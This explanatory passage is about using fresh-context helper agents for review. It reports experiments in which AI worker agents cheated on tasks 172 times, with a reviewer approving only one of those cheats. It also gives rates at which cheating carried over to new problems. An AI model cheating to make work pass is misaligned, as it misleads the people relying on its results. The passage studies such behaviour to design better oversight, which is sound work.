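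A fresh context can also be an advantage. The UT Austin slides recommend giving finished work to a new helper for review, because a helper that didn't make the original choices has no reason to defend them. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment was effectively such a helper. It ran on the same model as the workers, gpt-5.6-luna, but approved only 1 of their 172 cheats.

Cheating also passed poorly to a new agent. Vaid ran two experiments on whether cheating carries over to a new problem with an empty record. In one, each agent continued to the new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the other, a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. It cheated in 39% of cases when the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% when it had not.

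A fresh context leaves out most of the conversation, which removes both the bad habits of the agent that did the work and the limits the user set. An orchestrator can keep the limits without the habits by giving a reviewer the user's original request and the finished work, but not its own account of how it did the work. It could also give other helpers the user's exact words along with their instructions. This would avoid some of the losses that Sun and colleagues measured, although a long request may contain private details that a helper doesn't need.
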